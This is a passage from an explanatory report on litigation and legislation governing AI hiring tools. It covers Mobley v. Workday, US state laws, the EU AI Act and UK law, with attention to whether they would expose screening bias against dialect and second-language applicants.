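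Workday argued that it doesn't recommend or screen out applicants, so nobody belonged in the group. But it had stated in the case that its Candidate Skills Match feature extracts skills from the job posting and the application and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Judge Lin held that a tool can take part in a decision without rejecting anyone automatically, which matters for any vendor that gives recruiters scores as advice.

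On March 6, 2026, Lin held that job applicants, not just existing employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, explains that Lin also sent back for more detail the California-law claims of people outside the state and the claims of a plaintiff with cancer and asthma. HR Dive (2026) reports that the plaintiffs filed a new complaint later that month. In July, according to Law360, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately.

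On May 29, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler limited the evidence available to the plaintiffs. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that Workday doesn't have to hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday also doesn't have to produce its customers' applicant data, because Beeler found it didn't control that data, though some customers had told the plaintiffs to get it from Workday. Workday must disclose records about its own workforce, because it uses the same tools to hire.

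The ruling shows how hard it would be for someone outside the company to prove a dialect claim. If a company's lawyers test a filter for bias in order to give legal advice, the company can mention the testing in its publicity and still withhold the results from the people suing it.

On June 22, 13 days after the Justice Department's opinion, Lin let the California claims continue because the plaintiffs now alleged that Workday ran its screening from its California headquarters. Workday called the claims false and said its technology "looks only at job qualifications", according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Lin also dismissed a new claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs hadn't asked permission to add it, but the claim on behalf of Black applicants remained.

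Under the same ruling, the plaintiffs could still argue that software penalises illness through proxies, such as medical leave or gaps in employment. Someone might similarly argue that dialect is a proxy for race. But Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the dispute was about whether the plaintiffs had permission to add these allegations, so the ruling only weakly supports proxy claims in general.

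### The fight over a class action

The plaintiffs' request for a class action was originally due in January 2026. A week before the deadline, they asked for six more months, saying that Workday's late or incomplete documents had forced them to postpone nearly all their depositions (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). They filed the class action request on September 14. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, reports their claim, based on a Workday witness's testimony, that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers. Those figures measure use of the platform, not how many applications its AI features scored.

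Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026) summarises two responses that Workday filed on November 10. In one, Workday opposes the proposed classes, which allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. In the other, it asks Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argues that its customers make the hiring decisions, that each customer chooses which features to turn on, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people in the collective. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data didn't include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

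Workday also says the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same results, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that hadn't. If the features caused the rejections, one would expect more of them at the first group. However, the declarations come from people who joined a lawsuit after being rejected, so they would report mostly rejections from both groups whatever the software did. Comparing pass rates for all applicants would be far more informative.

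Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If the plaintiffs win, they can sue together, but they will still have to prove that the tools caused a disparity.

### Language in the Workday case

Nobody in the case has so far alleged that Workday's tools marked applicants down for dialect, accent or imperfect English. The 2024 order mentions postcode, college and group membership as signals from which software might infer race, and Mobley's example is his degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. Candidate Skills Match compares skills, so dialect would affect its results mainly if the tool failed to recognise a skill described in unfamiliar words.

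The agent theory could still apply to vendors whose tools do judge language. A company whose filter automatically rejects applicants over flagged posts resembles Workday as described in Mobley. One that runs an employer's own keyword list is closer to a spreadsheet maker. An interview-scoring company is probably closer to Workday, since the 2025 order treats scoring and ranking as taking part in the decision.

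The March hearing could also affect the sample size available for dialect claims. A gap that is hard to detect among 100 applicants to one employer can be clear among thousands screened by the same filter at many employers. If Lin decides that differences between Workday's customers prevent applicants from suing together, a future claimant who writes in AAE may have to prove the gap from one employer's records.

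## Rules written for automated hiring tools

The Workday plaintiffs rely on statutes that Congress passed decades before this kind of software existed, and they have struggled to get the records they need. Several states and the European Union now have rules written for automated decisions. Such rules can help an applicant who writes in a dialect or a second language by making unjustified gaps between groups unlawful, or by requiring someone to measure them. New York City's Local Law 144 requires measurement, but the measurement doesn't have to cover language. Most of the other US rules concern liability or notices.

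### Which state laws reach unintended bias

California, Illinois and New Jersey prohibit hiring tools that have a discriminatory effect, even if the employer didn't intend it. California's regulations, in force since October 1, 2025, apply the state's existing Fair Employment and Housing Act to automated tools. The central rule, quoted in Fox Rothschild's *Employment Discrimination Using AI Is Still Discrimination* (2025), covers discrimination against "a class of applicants" as well as against individuals. Bloomberg Law's *AI Hiring Bias Rules Adopted By California Civil Rights Board* (2025) reports that the council members who adopted the regulations emphasised that the rules create no new law.

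Illinois's HB 3773, in force since January 1, 2026, bars employers from using AI that "has the effect of" discriminating on the basis of protected classes. Byte Back's *Illinois Passes Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence in Employment Settings* (2024) lists national origin, ancestry and citizenship status among those classes. The law refers to "employees", but Burke Warren's *Illinois Human Rights Act Amended to Address Use of Artificial Intelligence* presumes that applicants are also protected, because the law mentions recruitment. The only proxy the law names is the zip code, so an applicant marked down for writing in African American English (AAE) would have to prove a discriminatory effect on Black applicants.

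New Jersey's rules on disparate impact claims took effect on December 15, 2025, less than eight months after President Trump told federal agencies to stop prioritising such claims. The rules apply the state's Law Against Discrimination to automated hiring tools, among many other practices. An applicant in New Jersey could therefore still bring a disparate impact claim under state law if the courts narrowed Title VII.

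Texas took the opposite approach. Its AI law, in force since January 1, 2026, prohibits AI systems deployed "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate". National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026) quotes a further clause under which a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to show intent. A filter that over-flags AAE because of mislabelled training data would almost never meet the intent requirement. But the AI law left in place the disparate impact provision in the state's older employment discrimination statute, so National Law Review goes too far in concluding that an employer could face no liability under Texas law for such a tool.

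Colorado's 2024 law would have gone further than any of these rules by requiring employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to carry out impact assessments, but it never took effect. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on April 27, 2026. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which covers decisions made from January 1, 2027. It consists mainly of notices and a right to human review, and leaves discrimination to the state's existing law.

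Connecticut's SB 5, signed on May 27, 2026, also relies mainly on notices. One provision, in effect since October 1, 2026, bars employers from defending themselves against a discrimination complaint by pointing to their use of a hiring tool. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, calls this the strictest employer-liability provision in any state. It probably changes little, because blaming the software was never a promising defence. Colorado's replacement law contains a similar rule.

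### Accent, English and dialect in California

California has unusually detailed rules on how applicants speak and write, which predate its AI regulations. The California Fair Employment & Housing Council's *Regulations Regarding National Origin Discrimination* prohibit discrimination based on accent unless the employer proves that the accent "interferes materially" with the ability to do the job. This is close to the standard in *Fragante*, but it explicitly puts the burden of proof on the employer.

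An employer that requires a certain level of English must show that the job needs it. Relevant factors include the kind of English (spoken, written, listening or reading), the proficiency required and the duties of the position. An employer that relies on a single "hireability" score would struggle to show this.

The same regulations may also protect dialect. They define national origin to include linguistic characteristics associated with a national origin group, and they count ethnic groups as such groups. An AAE speaker could argue that the dialect is a linguistic characteristic of an ethnic group, which would connect it to a protected trait more directly than Title VII allows. The argument seems to be untested, and an employer could reply that the drafters had foreign languages and accents in mind.

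The AI regulations add an example in which a system that analyses an applicant's tone of voice may discriminate on the basis of race or national origin, as quoted in Foley & Lardner's *California Leads the Way with New Regulations Addressing Use of AI*. The example concerns sound, so it doesn't directly cover a model that reads transcripts. But the regulations also define "proxy". The 2024 draft, explained in the California Civil Rights Council's *Proposed Modifications to Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2024), defined it as a neutral characteristic correlated with a protected one, which describes dialect well.

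### Résumé tools, detectors and public posts

California's definition covers nearly every tool in a hiring pipeline, including those that only assist a human decision. According to National Law Review, the final list of examples includes screening résumés for particular terms, analysing word choice or voice in online interviews, and analysing applicant data acquired from third parties. A social media report from a screening company would count as third-party data.

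Laws in Colorado and Connecticut cover a hiring tool only if its output affects the decision. Under Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the output must be more than a trivial factor and must influence the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring applicants. This test is easier to meet than New York City's, so it could cover an AI-text detector whose score a recruiter weighs alongside other evidence.

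Social media checks may fall outside both laws. Each law applies to technology that processes "personal data" as defined in the state's privacy law, which excludes information that people have made public. A screening company could argue that an applicant's public posts are not personal data. The applicant could answer that the company also used their name, email address and location to find the posts, and neither state's law resolves the question.

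Colorado's law has two more exclusions that vendors may try to use. The first is that it doesn't treat content moderation as a consequential decision. Vendors of conduct filters, which use the same kind of classifier, would have a weak claim to this exclusion, because an employer that rejects someone over a post is making a hiring decision, whatever the classifier was built for. The second covers activities related to fraud prevention, and companies that sell AI-text detectors as protection against fake applicants might claim it. Colorado's attorney general can adopt rules to clarify the law.

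### Whether anyone must test the tools

None of the six states requires an employer to test a hiring tool for bias. California and Connecticut encourage testing indirectly. In California, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a discrimination claim. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) lets a court or the state's human rights commission consider the quality and scope of the testing, the results, and what the employer did about them.

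These provisions could reward an employer for testing its conduct filter on African American English (AAE), but if the employer finds a threefold gap and keeps using the filter, the test becomes evidence against it. An employer might avoid this by having its lawyers run the test confidentially, as Workday did, but it would probably have to give up that confidentiality to use the results as a defence. It could also test only for race and sex, as in New York, and present that as a serious effort.

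Connecticut legislators considered a stricter bill in the same session. A committee report (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) describes two provisions that SB 5 lacks: bias audits and a power for the labor commissioner to suspend tools that violated the audit rules.

California's record-keeping rules may do more to expose a gap for second-language speakers. Employers must keep data from automated systems for four years. DCI Consulting's *CA FEHA Amendments Cheat Sheet* (2026) adds that they must collect each applicant's race, sex and national origin and keep those records for the same period. California claimants may therefore be able to compare outcomes by national origin, which is impossible in most states. But national origin is only a rough guide to first language, since many people born abroad grew up speaking English.

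### What a rejected applicant can find out

In Colorado, an employer must notify applicants before it uses a covered tool. If the tool contributes to a rejection, the employer has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in it. The applicant can then ask for the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of the data it used. These disclosures would show rejected applicants that a conduct filter had processed their posts, which most currently never learn, but not whether the filter flags AAE speakers more often.

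The applicant can also correct factual errors, but not opinions, predictions or scores, so this right, like the federal rules on background checks, does little to help with a misread joke. A request for human review is more promising. The reviewer must look at the underlying evidence, have authority to overturn the decision and not default to the tool's output. A manager who glances at the red scores and clicks "reject", as in the ICO's case study, would not meet these requirements.

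The right has two limits: the applicant has to ask, and the employer must provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". In the earlier example, the conduct filter wrongly flagged 60 harmless applicants in group B. If 30% of them ask for a review and the reviewer clears 90% of those, the number who return to the process is

60 × 0.3 × 0.9 ≈ 16

compared with 54 if a reader checks every flag automatically.

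Colorado also requires notices to be reasonably accessible to people with limited English. An employer must therefore help second-language applicants understand that software contributed to their rejection, but doesn't have to check whether the software lowers their scores because of their English.

Connecticut will require notices before hiring decisions from October 1, 2027. Each notice must identify the tool, the data it will use and how it will assess that data. The law doesn't require an explanation after a rejection. Illinois requires employers to give notice that they use AI. California's civil rights regulations don't require a comparable notice, but from January 1, 2027, separate privacy regulations will require larger businesses to give one and to explain on request how a tool produced its result.

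### Who enforces the state laws

Applicants can bring discrimination claims themselves in California, Illinois and New Jersey, usually starting with a state agency. In Illinois, penalties can reach $70,000 per violation for repeat offenders, according to National Law Review. Texas leaves enforcement of its AI law to the attorney general.

Colorado and Connecticut also leave enforcement of the notice rules to their attorneys general, so an applicant who never receives a notice can't sue over it. Colorado's legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. Until 2030, the state's attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. New York City's experience suggests that an enforcer that has few staff and waits for complaints won't find many violations.

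Applicants in Colorado can still sue for discrimination, and the new law may help them. It lets them hold both the employer and the tool's developer liable, each in proportion to its fault, and voids contract terms that shift one company's liability for its own discrimination to the other. For example, a vendor whose filter flags AAE too often couldn't use such a contract to shift its liability to its customers.

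### Federal attempts to override the states

In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and called for federal legislation to override them. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* describes the order as one of the complications around Colorado's original law, along with the lawsuit against that law.

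The state laws remain valid unless a court blocks them, because an executive order can't repeal a state statute and Congress has not overridden them. According to Mills, there was still no federal AI hiring law in late November 2026.

Much of the protection might also survive a federal law that cancelled only the rules about AI. The regulations in California and New Jersey interpret general discrimination statutes, which would still apply to hiring decisions. The notice requirements in Colorado and Connecticut are more vulnerable because they apply only to automated tools.

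### The European Union

Under the EU AI Act, software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates is classified as high-risk. The duties for such software were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to December 2, 2027.

From then on, a tool's provider must manage its risks, document how it works, and examine the training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The provider may process sensitive data such as ethnicity if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The employer must tell applicants that it is using the tool and assign trained people to oversee it. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. National authorities will enforce these duties, but providers of recruitment tools assess their own compliance and don't have to publish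 error rates.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi interpret the provider's duties as requiring proof, before a tool is used, that lawful changes in a job ad's wording don't make the tool disadvantage protected groups. The same reasoning would support testing the tool on matched answers in different dialects. But the Act doesn't mention dialect, and the duty to look for bias concerns discrimination that EU law already prohibits.

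That includes discrimination by ethnic origin, and the EU's Court of Justice has named language as a marker of an ethnic group. This helps second-language speakers more than speakers of regional dialects. In 2010, a labour court in Stuttgart held that East Germans are not an ethnic group, and a court might say the same of Bavarians. The bias that Bui and colleagues found against German dialects could therefore be lawful.

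The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already limits automated rejections. Article 22 gives people a right not to face a significant decision based solely on automated processing. One exception is explicit consent, but an applicant who consents can still demand human intervention and contest the result. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can count as an automated decision if the company receiving it relies on it heavily. A vendor's "fit" score might count for the same reason, even if a recruiter formally rejects the applicant. Applicants can use these rights to get a mistaken rejection reversed, but Article 22 doesn't require anyone to compare error rates between groups.

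### The United Kingdom

The UK's equivalent of disparate impact is indirect discrimination, under section 19 of the Equality Act 2010. A practice is unlawful if it puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer shows that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Race is a protected characteristic, and it includes nationality and ethnic or national origins. Language isn't listed, so a second-language speaker would usually have to connect the disadvantage to their nationality or origins.

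The most useful precedent for screening models is *Essop v Home Office* (2017). Civil servants had to pass a skills test to be promoted, and the pass rate for Black and minority ethnic candidates was 40% of the White rate, for reasons nobody knew. The Supreme Court held that the claimants didn't have to explain the gap. Likewise, an applicant who could show that a model rejects members of an ethnic group more often wouldn't have to prove whether dialect, vocabulary or something else was the cause. They would still need the pass rates, which the employer or vendor holds.

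Private employers have no general duty to test their tools. Public bodies must consider how their practices affect equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police partly because it hadn't taken reasonable steps to check its facial recognition software for racial or sex bias. A council that used an interview-scoring model without checking it for bias could face the same criticism.

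The UK relaxed its version of Article 22 in February 2026. Employers may now generally make significant decisions by software alone if they tell the applicant and allow them to comment, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The restrictions are tighter when the decision uses sensitive data such as ethnicity. The safeguards apply when there is no meaningful human involvement, and under the ICO's 2026 guidance, a quick click on "reject" doesn't count.

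### The laws compared

| Law | Reaches unintended bias | Testing required | What applicants learn | Enforcement | Would it reveal a language gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | No, but it counts as evidence | Little until privacy rules apply in 2027 | State agency, private claims | Possibly, through national origin records |
| Illinois | Yes | No | That the employer uses AI | State agencies, private claims | Only through a claim |
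| New Jersey | Yes | No | Nothing specific | State agency, private claims | Only through a claim |
| Colorado (2027) | Through older law | No | The tool's role in a rejection | Attorney general; private discrimination claims | Unlikely |
| Connecticut | Through older law | No, but it may count as evidence | The tool and data used, from October 2027 | Attorney general; commission for discrimination | Unlikely |
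| Texas AI law | No | No | Nothing specific | Attorney general | No |
| EU AI Act (December 2027) | Yes, through checks for bias | Yes, by the provider | An explanation on request | National authorities | Possibly |
| UK | Yes | Not for private employers | That software alone made the decision | Tribunals, ICO | Only through a claim |

### Arguments over the new duties

Employers object most to the cost of complying with different standards in each state. A company hiring in both Texas and California faces one AI law that requires proof of intent and another that doesn't. According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*, business groups also criticised the risk-management and impact-assessment duties in Colorado's first law as too broad. Their objection is partly reasonable, since a long assessment can cover many risks without measuring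 any error rates. But it doesn't apply well to a narrow test for dialect, which by the earlier calculation can take about 12 hours of labelling.

Vendors want to protect trade secrets and avoid liability for how customers configure their tools. Colorado lets companies withhold trade secrets and limits a developer's liability to uses it intended or marketed. The California Civil Rights Council argued instead that trade secrecy is a reason for vendors to share responsibility. It cited a 2017 case in which a Houston school district couldn't verify its teachers' performance scores because the vendor refused to disclose the algorithm. An employer in that position can't check whether a hiring tool penalizes applicants for their dialect.

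Civil rights groups such as the ACLU favour independent testing and a right to sue. They argue that notices leave applicants, who have the least information, to detect unequal false positives, and the evidence supports them. A rejected applicant in Colorado will be able to learn which tool read their answers, but calculating a false positive rate requires data from hundreds of other applicants. However, mandatory audits can also miss unequal false positives, as New York City's do, which weakens the groups' case.
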